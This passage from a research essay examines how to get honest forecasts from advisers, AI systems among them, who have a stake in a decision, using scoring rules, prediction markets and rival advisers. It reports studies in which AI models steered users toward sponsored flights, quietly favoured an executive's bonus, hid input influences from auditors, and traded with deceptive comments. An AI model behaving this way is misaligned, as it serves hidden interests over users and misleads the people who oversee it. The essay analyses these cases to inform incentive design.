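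Wüthrich and colleagues' adaptive-payment mechanism improves on an even spread of penalties when changes in the forecast affect the decision only in some ranges. It keeps the decision maker's preferred rule but penalizes lies more where that rule is steep. Half of the incentive is spread evenly across all forecasts, and the other half is concentrated where reports affect the decision. For example, if spending varies only between forecasts of 40% and 60%, a small lie in that range carries six times the penalty of the same lie elsewhere. For the flood barrier, the rule is equally steep everywhere, so the mechanism reduces to a quadratic payment.

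For decisions that are linear over some range of forecasts and constant outside it, the mechanism comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. The decision maker can reduce the distortion further by limiting each adviser's influence, such as by ignoring the part of any report that lies more than ten points from a chosen central value, but will then respond less to an honest adviser with unusual information.

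### When a briber has to pay for the lie

Exact honesty becomes possible again if the stake comes from a rational briber. Suppose the city plans to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the average forecast, and a construction company earns 5% of what the city spends. The company can promise the experts a share of the total spending, but it would owe them that share even on the $30 million the city was going to spend anyway. If the payments for accuracy are large enough, any bribe costs the company more than it earns from the extra spending.

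Wüthrich and colleagues show that a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough. For the city, that means $100 million with one expert, $5 million with 20, or $1 million with 100. With 20 experts, one who forecasts a 90% chance of a severe flood receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and about $50,000 if it doesn't.

This guarantee holds only if the decision has no sudden jumps and the minimum level of spending is above zero. It also depends on the form of the bribe. If the company promised a share of only the spending above $30 million, it could buy the same influence for less, and for very little when the experts thought a flood unlikely. Wüthrich and colleagues' model doesn't allow such a bribe, though a real company could easily offer one.

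They also simulated a lender, using data from 79 farmers in four Ugandan villages who had received loans of about $80. Other villagers had estimated each farmer's chance of repaying, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full. The simulated lender earns 20% on a repaid loan, loses the whole amount otherwise, and bases the size of the loan on the advisers' average forecast. A friend of the borrower gains 10% of the loan and could bribe the advisers.

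Lending the maximum to everyone would return 2%. After paying the advisers, the best version of the mechanism returned 5% with 500 advisers per borrower and 5.7% with 1,000. With ten, it returned only 1.9%, although a less responsive rule beat 2%. The simulation sets the budget at the level the theorem requires and assumes that every report is honest, so it estimates what honest forecasts are worth to a lender but doesn't test whether the payments would produce them.

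The payments can also become very small. At the most profitable setting with 500 advisers, the theorem's budget is about 75 cents on an $80 loan, or 0.15 cents per adviser. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a fixed budget among more people weakens each person's incentive to make a careful forecast. AI systems seem to avoid this problem, since a lender could collect hundreds of their forecasts cheaply.

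### Copies of the same AI

Consulting more advisers helps only if the total stake does not grow with their number. If a city consults n copies of one AI system and each has the same stake c, the total stake is nc. This n cancels the n in the denominator of the flood-barrier formula, so the distortion is cℓ²/(2B) however many copies the city consults. This is an inference from the formula, not a result Wüthrich and colleagues state.

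The table gives the extra spending when the slope is $100 million, the budget is $5 million, and an adviser with a stake gains 0.1% of what the city spends.

| Number of advisers | Extra spending if one has the stake | Extra spending if all have the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |

The result is the same if a single operator has the stake and directs all the copies. The operator would gain 0.1% of the spending only once, but it could move every forecast together. With the whole budget at risk, it would still overstate each forecast by one percentage point. The city would do no better than with one adviser. It would benefit from consulting more advisers only if their stakes differed, which is hard to arrange if they all run on the same model.

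### Asking for the stake as well as the forecast

A decision maker that doesn't know the stake could ask for it. In Cowgill's main example, a manager privately knows both the chance of high demand and what an expansion would be worth to her, a number between −1 and 1. The firm gains 1 from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. It asks the manager for both numbers and expands if they add up to at least 1. If it expands and demand turns out to be low, the manager pays the firm 1.

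Suppose her stake is 0.7 and she thinks the chance of high demand is 40%. The numbers add up to 1.1, so the firm expands. She expects to pay 0.6 for something worth 0.7 to her, and she can't do better by misreporting either number.

In effect, the firm has sold her the decision. It expects to lose 0.2 on the project itself and goes ahead because it expects to receive 0.6 from her. That may suit a firm that wants only profit, but a city may not want the size of its flood barrier to depend on how much its adviser would pay for a larger one.

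Hidden stakes can be expensive even when they are small. Cowgill considers a project that gains or loses $1 million, run by a manager whose stake is between −$5,000 and $5,000. If the firm knew her stake, it would earn about $250,000 on average. If it doesn't, it earns $240,663 under the best contract. Not knowing the stake costs the firm about $9,300, which is more than any manager could gain or lose from the project.

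Part of this cost arises because an expansion offer with a charge for low demand is worth more to an optimistic manager. The firm can't take back that gain, because she could report a lower forecast and get the same offer. To limit what it gives away, the firm also approves some projects it should reject and rejects some it should approve. When stakes are small, the cost is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of their range, so cutting the range to an eighth cuts the cost only to about a quarter.

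### What counts as payment to an AI

Human experts can spend the money they earn. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the reward it gets in training. The case for rewarding honesty looks better here than it does for people, because points are free and a developer can raise b from 100 to 10,000 by changing a number. For the model that also earns 3 points for every accepted recommendation, this shrinks the window from about 17 percentage points to about 1.7.

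But the reward for accuracy matters only relative to the reward for users' approval, and a developer that wants a popular product has a reason not to make the latter negligible. Accuracy can also be rewarded only when there is an outcome to score, and most conversations don't supply one. The rewards stop after training, so any honesty that training produced has to persist without them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a deployed language model's answer, honest or not, need not lead directly to any reward or punishment.

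Promising a model money in the prompt doesn't seem to be a substitute. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving sudoku puzzles, and found that offers of money had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot experiment with a fictional currency, found a small gain in accuracy that wasn't statistically significant. But the size of the bets indicated how confident the models were, since bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and very small bets were much less reliable. Neither experiment gave the models a reason to lie, so neither shows whether such payments could outweigh a stake.

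Models can respond strongly to payoffs when the prompt spells them out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models' reports about which parts of an input had influenced their answers. An auditor can check such a report by changing one part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. If the auditor mainly checks the parts that the model calls important, and random error makes each check lower the model's score on average, the model can score best by calling nothing important, even under a proper scoring rule. When told the payoffs explicitly, five commercial models almost always switched between hiding influences and reporting them as the audit rule changed. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some checks that the report can't affect. Likewise, a decision maker that scores only a sample of forecasts should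 not let the forecasts determine which ones it scores.

The decision maker could instead pay the AI's operator, either directly or through the prospect of future business. But the operator may also have a lot to gain from swaying the decision. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Even a modest commission is expensive to outweigh. Suppose an AI travel agent forecasts the chance of missing a cheap connection, and its operator earns $50 if the customer books a more expensive flight instead. To keep the misreporting window to five percentage points, b would have to be 50/0.05², or $20,000 per forecast.

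Changing the question may cost far less than paying the adviser. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told models acting as travel assistants that certain airlines were sponsors. Ten open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%.

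A compensation rule also requires the decision maker to know whose interests the AI is serving. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models for investment advice and told some of them that they reported to a chief executive whose bonus depended on current earnings. These models recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the investment when earnings were set to fall just short of the target than when earnings were set to clear it. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points, and the difference between the two increases was only weakly significant. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was another executive's. The instructions told the models to be objective and never asked them to protect the bonus. A board that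 wanted to deduct the AI's stake from its payment would have had little idea that the stake existed or how large it was.

### Decisions larger than any budget

An adviser's stake often grows with the size of the decision, and the payments then have to grow too. To keep the misreporting window to a width w, b must be e/w². Suppose a council is deciding on a $1 billion project and its estimate of the adviser's stake could be off by 1% of that amount, or $10 million. Keeping the window to ten percentage points requires a b of $1 billion. If b were only $10 million, the window would cover every belief below 50%.

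The council can reduce the cost by asking for a deposit. The operator puts up b, gets back b minus b times the squared error, and receives a fixed fee of b/4 so that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money. The incentives are the same as before. If all beliefs are equally likely, the average cost to the council falls to b/12, which is still about $83 million for the $1 billion project. The operator would also have to be able to lose $750 million on a single forecast.

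## The view that markets correct manipulators

A decision maker that can't afford to outweigh an adviser's stake could rely partly on other traders to correct manipulation. If someone pushes the price in a prediction market away from what the evidence supports, anyone who knows better can profit by pushing it back. On this view, manipulators lose money to the traders who correct the price, so a decision maker can usually trust it.

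This argument covers attempts to move a price, but not attempts to change the event being bet on. If a software employee bets that a product will ship late and then delays it, the high price on a late release turns out to be right, and traders who suspect the plan do best by pushing that price even higher.

### The market scoring rule

Hanson, who proposed decision markets, also designed the market scoring rule, a way to run a market with few traders. The sponsor sets a starting price, and traders change it one at a time. Each trader receives the score of its new price minus the score of the price it replaced.

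Under the quadratic payment with b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 40% gains 9 if the event doesn't happen and loses 11 if it does. If the trader believes the chance is 40%, it expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1, more than from any other move. In general, a trader who believes the chance is q and finds the price at p expects to gain b(q − p)² by moving the price to q.

When these payments are added up, every price between the first and the last cancels out, so the sponsor pays only for the overall improvement in the forecast. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor pays at most 25 in total under this quadratic rule, or about 69 under the logarithmic rule with the same b, however many people trade.

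A manipulator's losses therefore go to the other traders. If the evidence supports 40% and a manipulator moves the price to 50%, it expects to lose 1, and the trader who moves the price back expects to gain 1. If the manipulator moves it to 60%, the expected transfer is 4. But the trader who corrects the price needs capital, because it has to risk losing 11 to earn an expected 1, and it may have to wait months for the outcome.

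### Manipulators as a subsidy

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can even make prices more accurate. In their model, the manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know exactly. The average target has no effect on prices, because traders who expect a push of ten points deduct ten points. But the more uncertain traders are about the target, the more they can gain from being well informed, and this can raise the average accuracy of the price.

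For example, suppose research into an event costs 0.5, and the price is typically five points away from what the research would show. Under the quadratic rule, correcting the price would earn an average of 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so nobody does the research. Now suppose manipulators also push the price ten points up or down at random, and nobody can recognise these pushes without doing the research. A correction then earns an average of 100 × (0.05² + 0.10²) = 1.25, so somebody does the research and removes both errors. The price ends up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulators.

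Hanson defends the argument in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, against the objection that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a climate market if that weakened support for clean energy laws. He describes manipulators as noise traders, meaning people whose trades are unrelated to what an asset is worth. He accepts that a single attempt at manipulation can move the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But he argues that, on average, traders trade more and gather more information when they know manipulators may be present, though he adds that this isn't an absolute guarantee.

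Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) describe the set-up in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*. Participants received different private information about an asset's value and then traded the asset. In one version, half of them also earned more when the median price was higher, so they had a reason to push prices up whatever they knew. They tried, but prices were as accurate as they were without this incentive, because the other traders were willing to trade at lower prices.

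The conditions favoured correction, because everyone knew that some traders were manipulators, though not which ones, and half of the participants had no reason to manipulate. But Porter and other colleagues later found that well-funded traders whose only aim was to manipulate could destroy the information in a laboratory market's prices and mislead people who relied on them (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*).

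The awareness of manipulation that helps traders correct a price can also stop a decision maker from using that price. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### When only the manipulator has the information

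Hanson and Oprea's argument assumes that other traders can find out what the manipulator knows. Chen and colleagues study a trader who has private evidence and a stake in a decision that depends on the final price. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker trades first, followed by a trader with no stake in the decision. The market uses the logarithmic rule with b set to 1.

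In one worked example, the company puts the chance of widespread flu at 64% if its evidence points to a bad season and 54% if it points to a mild one. The second trader combines its own evidence with what it infers about the company's. Convincing the second trader that the company has evidence of a bad season raises the final price by ten points, which is worth 0.1 to the company.

1. If the second trader took the company's forecast at face value, a company with evidence of a mild season would report 64% instead of 54%. It would expect to lose only 0.021 in the market and to gain 0.1 outside it, so honesty is not an equilibrium.
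2. The same company would not report more than about 75%, because its expected market loss would then exceed 0.1.
3. A company with evidence of a bad season can therefore report 75% and be believed. This costs it only about 0.028, because 75% is closer to what it really believes.
4. The second trader works out what the company knows and sets the final price correctly.

The final price contains all the evidence even though the company's forecast was about eleven points too high. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get qualifications that would take less able workers too much effort. The correction works because somebody trades after the company. If the company could trade last, just before the CDC placed its order, the false price would determine the decision, as it would with a single adviser.

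This solution works only if a company with evidence of a bad season is willing to report at least as high a chance of one as a company with evidence of a mild season would. Chen and colleagues prove that it always is if the two traders' evidence is independent, but they also give a case in which it isn't. In that case, a company with evidence of a mild season almost always faces a second trader whose own evidence makes the company's report decisive, while a company with evidence of a bad season rarely does. The company with evidence of a mild season therefore has more to gain from being believed, and no report can show which evidence a company has.

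Information can also be lost when separation is possible. In another equilibrium of the worked case above, the company reports 64% whatever it knows. The second trader learns nothing from this report but would take any other as a sign of a mild season, so the company keeps to 64%. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibrium instead, though they can't rule this one out. One reason is that the informative equilibrium gives the two traders the highest combined payoff if each further rise in the price is worth at least as much to the company as the last.

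If everyone knows that the company has a stake, its costly overstatement can prove what it knows. This can fail if there is only some chance that the company has a stake. A company with no stake has no reason to overstate, so it reports 64% if it has evidence of a bad season. A company with a stake and evidence of a mild season can copy that report at an expected cost of 0.021. Chen and colleagues prove that when the stake is this large, no equilibrium always lets the second trader tell these two companies apart, even if that trader knows the exact probability of a stake. AI traders are likely to create this kind of doubt, because a trade doesn't reveal who operates an agent or what its instructions are.

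Uncertainty about the manipulator makes prices more accurate in Hanson and Oprea's model and less accurate in Chen and colleagues'. The results differ because traders in the first model can respond by gathering more information, while in the second only the company has the missing evidence. A reader commenting on *Rah Price Manipulators* objected that if traders reverse every price move that their own research doesn't support, an insider with real information can't move the price either. Markets are better at correcting manipulation than at revealing a fact that only an interested trader knows.

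Traders distort the price less when they have a stake in the event rather than in the decision. Suppose a company earns more in a bad flu season whatever the CDC orders. Moving the price would not change that income, so the company has no reason to mislead anyone. If it dislikes risk, it might still trade to insure itself against a mild season.

### What happened when researchers pushed real prices

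The largest field test took place on Manifold, a site whose users traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 of its markets into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. With random assignment, a lasting difference in average prices between the groups shows the effect of their trades.

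| Time after the trade | Average gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Suppose a council approves a project if the market puts its chance of success at 50% or more. If someone pushed the price from 47% to 52% and it recovered at the average rate, it would still be at about 50.4% after 30 days and just below 50% by day 60. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would have cost more than 200 units ($2) to move.

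Their model of trading suggests why prices recover only partly. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they don't bet enough to remove the whole error. In a simulation, 11 traders who disagreed about the event undid only about 40% of a five-point push. Traders may also treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it. If they rely on the price completely, nobody corrects it.

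Prices returned faster in busier markets. After a week, traders had undone 51% of the push in markets with some trading in the day before it, compared with 19% in the rest. They had undone 33% in markets with more traders and 17% in those with fewer, and 31% in markets with more comments and 16% in those with fewer. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, giving traders an independent estimate, they had undone 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere. These comparisons fit the model, but only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

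Real money alone did not make prices hard to manipulate when Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the site's currency for dollars. They moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. On every day they measured, average prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. In markets with recent trading, traders undid about 43% of the push, similar to the 51% in the main experiment.

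These experiments are strong evidence that a small, unexpected push to a market's price can last. They are weaker evidence about Hanson's claim, because the other traders had no particular reason to expect manipulation. A market known to guide an important decision might attract more money and more suspicion. A real manipulator could also do more than Rasooly and Rozzi did, by trading repeatedly or posting comments that make the new price look reasonable.

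An earlier experiment found much faster correction. In a 1998 paper, the economist Colin Camerer reported placing large bets on racehorses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that people who bet on races every week may largely agree on what the odds should be, which makes a false price easier to recognise.

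### Large traders and publicity

Some traders may want to move a price because the price itself is reported as news. Chen and colleagues cite a party that emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin state election, encouraging them to buy its contracts to influence voters. The effect on the price was temporary. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade on the 2012 US presidential winner at Intrade, a prediction market. They found that one well-funded trader made a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation, although the market's forecasts remained accurate overall.

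Attempts at manipulation can involve far more money today. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that earlier evidence that these markets are accurate came largely from ones that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. That year, a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. A large bet isn't necessarily manipulation, since a trader who expects to be right would place the same one.

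Smart and colleagues simulated an election market to see how long a wealthy, biased trader could distort the price. Each simulated bettor has a budget, a level of expertise and a degree of stubbornness, and receives a new, imperfect signal of public opinion at every step. The biased trader temporarily shifts the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital times the size of its error. If the price were the average belief weighted by capital, a trader with 20% of the money who overrated a candidate by 30 points would raise it by six points.

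The distortion lasts longer when other bettors follow the price or learn slowly. In the model's equation for beliefs, a bettor with the typical stubbornness of 0.3 keeps 3% of a mistaken belief after three steps, ignoring errors in the new signals, while one with a stubbornness of 0.9 keeps 73%. The simulations may understate how long the distortion lasts when news is rare, as with a ten-year project, because the simulated bettors never have to wait for new evidence.

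Manipulating a publicized price can change the event the market is predicting. If a higher price persuades people to vote for a candidate, the manipulator's contracts become more likely to pay out, so the risk of losing money no longer reliably deters it. Smart and colleagues say researchers have not settled whether prediction markets influence elections this way, but recommend considering limits on trade sizes or budgets as a precaution.

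### AI agents as traders

AI agents could make corrections easier by lowering the cost of research. In the earlier example, nobody would spend 0.5 to correct an error worth 0.25, but an agent that could do the research for 0.05 would. The price would then be accurate without a subsidy from manipulators. This assumes that agents can work out what other traders know from their trades.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested that ability in 1,772 small markets run with eight language models. Three agents took turns trading under a logarithmic market scoring rule. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed 1 million, determined the answer to the market's question. Each agent knew one or two of the facts, and together they always knew enough to settle the question.

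| Difficulty | What each agent knew | When the answer was yes | Actual facts | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one fact | at least two facts were "yes" | three "yes" | almost 1 |
| Medium | one fact | all three were "yes" | two "yes", one "no" | almost 1 |
| Hard | one fact | all three were "yes" | three "yes" | 0.73 |
| Very hard | two facts | exactly two were "yes" | three "yes" | 0.50 |

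In theory, rational traders should reach the correct price in all four cases. In the very hard case, the first agent sees two "yes" facts, doesn't know the third, and should set the price at 0.5. The second agent also sees two "yes" facts and should leave the price there. The third agent sees two "yes" facts as well, but it can work out what the second agent would have done if the third agent's missing fact were "no". The second agent would have seen one "yes" and one "no". It would also have known that the first agent had not seen two "no" facts, because the first agent would have set the price at 0 if it had. The second agent could therefore have concluded that exactly two facts were "yes" and raised the price to 1. It didn't, so the missing fact must be "yes", and the correct price is 0.

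The models usually failed to complete this chain of reasoning. Galanis compares this limit to that of people, most of whom reason no more than two steps about what others think. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models did better in the three easier cases but no better in the hardest, where their prices were near 0.5 instead of close to the wrong answer. Those prices would at least mislead a decision maker less.

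Galanis also set the starting price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to see whether a distorted price would mislead the agents. The starting price made little difference on average, but it mattered in the very hard markets. This fits the view that traders correct a false price when they can work out the right one.

Letting the agents post public comments, giving them more rounds, or telling them to maximise profits over the whole market instead of the current round had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Theory predicts this for rational traders, because somebody can profit by correcting a wrong price whatever the others say and however far ahead they plan.

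The agents' messages suggest another reason why the instruction to plan ahead made no difference. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average much shorter than their private reasoning and left information out. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market had nine rounds, as if it might end after each of them. But they didn't reveal more at their own last chance to trade, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis concludes that the agents had some sense of strategy but could not plan ahead. Telling them what had happened in earlier markets didn't make prices more accurate, and it made their comments more deceptive.

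None of these agents had a stake in a decision, so the experiment shows how well language models can pool information, but not how well they would resist a manipulator. It also used teams of only three agents, whereas in real markets AI agents trade alongside people and simpler programs. In May 2026 the trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Bots that look for mispriced contracts did much of the trading on Manifold when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiments, yet the price changes the researchers caused still lasted for weeks.

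Agents that trade badly can have the same effect as Hanson's manipulators, because better-informed traders can profit from the agents' losses, which gives them a reason to do more research. The models in *Prediction Arena* lost money on both Kalshi and Polymarket, even though on Polymarket they could save beliefs and plans for later trading.

A large number of AI traders doesn't guarantee that a market will correct itself. If one operator controls them all, they add no independent money. If they run on the same model and treat the price as evidence in the same way, they may all accept a false price.

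## The view that rival advisers keep each other honest

Other traders in a market cannot easily correct a trader who has a stake in the decision and is the only one who knows the important fact. But if two advisers both know it and want opposite decisions, each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. Courts rely on this when they hear from both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. A group that consults AI systems could do the same by choosing systems with opposing stakes in the decision.

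### What opposed interests bring out

The classic result comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), which studies whether competition between advisers brings out everything relevant when they can withhold evidence but not fake it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result as showing that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, at least one adviser wants the decision maker to know them.

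Suppose a construction company wants a city to spend as much as possible on a flood barrier, and a taxpayers' group wants it to spend as little as possible. Both have the engineer's estimate of the right amount, between 0 and 1. The city is naive and spends 0.5 if nobody shows it the estimate. The company shows any estimate above 0.5 and the taxpayers' group shows any estimate below 0.5, so the city always spends the right amount. If only the company advised the city, it would never see an estimate below 0.5.

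A second construction company would not help, because it would hide the same estimates as the first. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advisers is not generally enough to bring out the evidence when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. When the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what the advisers want, competition may be unnecessary, because the decision maker's scepticism about silence already leads advisers to disclose the evidence.

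When disclosing evidence is costly, having rivals can lead an adviser to disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that an adviser expects other people's evidence to move the decision maker, on average, towards the adviser's own belief. An adviser with favourable evidence therefore loses less by withholding it, since a rival's evidence will probably correct part of the bad impression that silence creates. Each adviser may then disclose less when others disclose more, and the decision maker can end up worse off with more advisers. If it is instead costly to hide or falsify evidence, the same expectation makes deception less rewarding, and rivals encourage one another to be honest.

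### When competition hides information

Competition can lead to less disclosure even when disclosure is free. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either say nothing or reveal whether its own drug works well for each patient. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1, followed by the share who buy from company 2.

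| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. To the other 80%, its drug looks worse than company 2's, so it loses all those among them who always buy something. Each company sells more by saying nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal.

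The problem disappears if each company can also publish trials of its rival's drug, because it would gladly do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general condition: whatever the other advisers reveal, each adviser must be able, on its own, to bring about any more informative result that the whole group could produce. If this holds, no equilibrium in which advisers don't randomise is less informative than collusion, whatever the advisers want. If it fails, competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences.

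The condition is a reason to give every AI adviser access to all the evidence and to ask it about all the options. If each system can assess only its own operator's proposal, it is in the same position as the drug companies. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that advisers choose at the same time, that evidence costs nothing to produce, and that no adviser can obscure another's evidence with useless messages. The last assumption may not hold for an AI system that can write a thousand pages in a minute.

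More rivals can help even when advisers can report only on themselves. If none of three drug companies reveals information, each sells to a third of the patients who always buy, or about 17% of all patients. A company that reveals information while the others stay silent sells to 20%, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all three to stay silent. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds a similar pattern in a model where advisers compete for a decision maker's business by revealing the quality of their own proposals. Each adviser reveals more as rivals are added, and disclosure becomes complete as the number of advisers grows without limit.

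### When the advisers' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to people who can choose among several AI systems, none of which fully shares their aims. Some weighted average of the systems' utilities has to be close to the user's utility, but no single system's utility has to be.

Write u for the user's utility and Uᵢ for that of system i. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

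w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

differs from u by at most ε, whatever the user does and whatever the facts turn out to be. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug makers. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each. The doctor's utility is the patient's health, and each system's utility is the same plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, exactly one system gets the extra 0.3, so the average utility of the three is the patient's health plus 0.1. That constant doesn't affect which drug is best, so the condition holds exactly even though every system is biased.

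Now suppose that exercise is sometimes better than any drug. The average still adds 0.1 for every drug but adds nothing for exercise, so the biases no longer cancel. The best choice of c splits this difference, which makes ε equal to 0.05.

Suppose none of the systems mentions exercise and the doctor prescribes the three drugs equally often. By revealing that exercise is better, a system would give up an average gain of 0.1. Every system therefore benefits from doing so if exercise improves the patient's health by 0.12 more than the drugs do, but none does if the difference is 0.08. If the doctor prescribes some drugs more often than others, the company that sells least would lose the least, so its system would reveal that exercise is better at a smaller health difference than the others would.

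The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching to the policy a perfectly aligned adviser would use. If switching has the same result whichever system does it, we can take the weighted average of these comparisons. The systems' weighted average utility in equilibrium is then at least as high as it would be with the aligned adviser. That average is within ε of the user's utility in both cases, so the user loses at most 2ε. In the exercise example, 2ε is 0.1, which is also the loss at which the systems start to speak up.

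Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. All three assume that the systems commit to their policies and that the user knows those policies.

In one version, the user talks to all the systems and reasons perfectly. If an aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action given their combined knowledge, the user comes within 2ε of that result in every equilibrium.

Another version allows for a less careful user, who honestly reports their current estimates during the conversation and then usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. An aligned adviser only has to teach the user roughly how good each option is. The proof that conversation achieves this assumes that the user's knowledge becomes less useful once they learn what the system knows, and vice versa. With two options, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 with 99% probability only after about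 600 trillion rounds, far more than a realistic conversation would have. Real conversations may do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

In the last version, the user tests all the systems and then deals only with the best. The user again comes within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would provide, this time regardless of how the information is distributed. The user's actions still affect the payoff of a system that isn't chosen, so that system has an incentive to offer a slightly more helpful policy than the winner's. This version is also the easiest to put into practice, because an employer can compare several products before signing a contract with one.

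Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted mixture of models' preferences can approximate a user's. They asked a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios from the viewpoint of an ordinary person, treated those scores as the user's utility, and created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mixture of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. In a similar test with film ratings, which used real viewers' average ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Mixtures of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also matched individual Americans' answers better than any single model's did.

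A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows any weights. A more serious limitation is that these tests measured average squared error, while the theorem depends on the largest error in any situation. A mixture could match the user on almost every film and still be badly wrong about the one decision an operator wants to influence.

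Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small invented games with up to six advisers, where the user deals only with the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. Adding a second adviser usually brought a large improvement.

### Shared biases, collusion and hard calculations

The drug makers' shared interest in selling some drug shows how the mixed-utility condition can fail. Collina and colleagues offer another reason to expect it to hold: if developers all aim at the user's utility and make independent errors, those errors should average out. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula requires about 415 independent models for a 95% chance that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state. A well-weighted average may need fewer models, but a few large developers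 that use similar data and training methods are unlikely to make independent errors, and adding models does not remove an error they all share.

Variety is also not enough if the advisers ignore one another. In a court example from Collina and colleagues, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge wants the correct verdict, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal. The two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, but each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist.

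1. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who heard nothing else would convict.
2. The defence lawyer commits to report "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant reported as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits in a tie.
3. The judge convicts half of the guilty defendants and acquits everyone else, and so is right two thirds of the time.

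The judge would have been right just as often by convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer's policy into account would gain by revealing who was guilty. An AI system that developers train to persuade users one at a time, without considering what else those users hear, may behave like the lawyers who ignore each other.

However, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that finding an adviser's best response to a rival is NP-hard even with only two advisers, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. Each message the rival might send leaves the decision maker with a different belief, and the adviser has to choose one policy that works across all of them. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general.

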